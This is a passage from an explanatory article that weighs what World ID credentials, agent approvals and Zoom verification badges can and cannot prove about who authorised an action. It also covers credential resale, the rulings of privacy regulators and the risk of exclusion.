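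AgentKit also has a "human in the loop" function that pauses the agent until a person approves a particular action. Developers can already add it through tools from Vercel, a web-hosting company. AiNews' *World ID Expands Human Verification for AI Agents and Apps* explains that the resulting proof shows a unique human authorised the action, and that others can check it later.

This is closer to a signed approval, but it doesn't by itself show that the right person approved. An assistant or a thief could approve the transfer to Vendor X with his own World ID, because both are real people. The company would have to record which World ID belongs to the manager, so it would face the problem of enrolment again. That record would also remove the manager's anonymity within the company, which is one of the main advantages of such a credential.

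Adler and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They write that a website may sometimes need to know exactly whom an agent represents, which will probably require a fuller system for verifying agents. Dock's *Inside World ID*, a summary of a talk about the technology, concludes that agents need "accountable delegation" more than proof of human.

### A badge on video calls

World has also made a tool for meetings like the one at Arup. It compares the face picture from the Orb, a new selfie taken on the participant's phone, and the video that others on the Zoom call see. If all three match, a badge appears on the participant's video.

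The badge lasts 24 hours by default, and employers can extend it to 30 days, as Torpey (2026) reports in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next Zoom Call*. A badge from a morning meeting is therefore weak evidence of who is using the account in the afternoon. Hosts can ask for a new check during a call, for example before someone authorises a transfer, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*.

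| Evidence | Was it the right person? | Was that person present now? | Did they approve this exact action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a delegated World ID | Shows only that some verified person is behind it | No | No |
| "Human in the loop" approval | Only if the company has linked the World ID to the manager | Yes, at the time of approval | Yes, if the proof covers the payment details |
| Zoom badge | Only if the company knows whose World ID it is | At some point in the past 24 hours, by default | No |

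None of these tools shows whether the person understood the request. Fideuram's chairman could have had a World ID and approved the same transfers.

World offered the Zoom tool to all of Zoom's business customers in October 2026, alongside products for banks, but no bank had publicly signed up. Some of the first financial firms to try it, or their cryptocurrency divisions, had also bought World's digital currency, so their interest is weak evidence of demand from other companies.

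### Selling and lending credentials

A person can pass the iris scan and then let somebody else use the credential. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if websites set no limits, where people verify accounts and hand them over to AI. Similar services already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out.

They reply that limits make selling credentials less profitable. Each person has only one credential per issuer to sell, a website can restrict how many accounts each credential supports, and a suspended user can't keep coming back under new names. Expiry dates and repeated checks also make a sold credential less useful. World's selfie check should stop a buyer who has only the seller's phone, but not one who pays the seller to take a selfie whenever one is required.

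The reply is persuasive for attacks that need many identities. Someone who wants 10,000 fake accounts on a site that allows one per person would have to recruit 10,000 people. But a thief who wants to approve a single $500,000 payment needs only one verified human, and he can be that person.

### Privacy and exclusion

Several authorities have objected to how World collects biometric data. According to Torpey, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop scanning in May 2024 and called its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". A year later, Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the data it had collected there because it had obtained consent by offering people its digital currency. The Philippine regulator raised a similar objection in October 2025 and ordered World to stop.

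Tiago Sada, the chief product officer at World's developer, says people don't have to give the company their photos, and points to its published code. Keeping the pictures on the phone reduces what a thief could take from a central server, but it doesn't answer the objection that people agreed to a scan because someone paid them.

Adler and colleagues would let people choose among several issuers, some of which need no biometrics, and would have auditors check what data each issuer keeps. They warn that tying a credential to a digital currency can complicate the relationship between issuer and holder. They endorse no particular system, but two of the paper's three lead authors worked at OpenAI, which Altman runs, and they thank an employee of World's developer for contributing ideas.

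A website that requires a credential also shuts out people who can't get one. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. They suggest that a personhood credential could be easier to get than an official digital identity, but warn that access will probably be uneven between countries at first if issuers rely mainly on government documents. They also expect less economic exclusion if websites require the credential only for extra features. For now, a bank in the United States could hardly require World ID, because only about 1.1 million World ID users live in North America.

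People with personhood credentials also need a way to recover them after losing a phone. World used to tie each credential to one device, and added account recovery in the April 2026 version. Adler and colleagues describe a conflict between security and the limit of one credential per person. If owners can quickly cancel and replace a stolen credential, thieves have less reason to steal it, but if replacement is too easy, one person may end up with several. Privacy makes this harder, because an issuer that stores very little about its users has little to check a claimant against. The issuer could require another iris scan, but the user would then have to visit an Orb, as an employee might have to visit an office to collect a new key.
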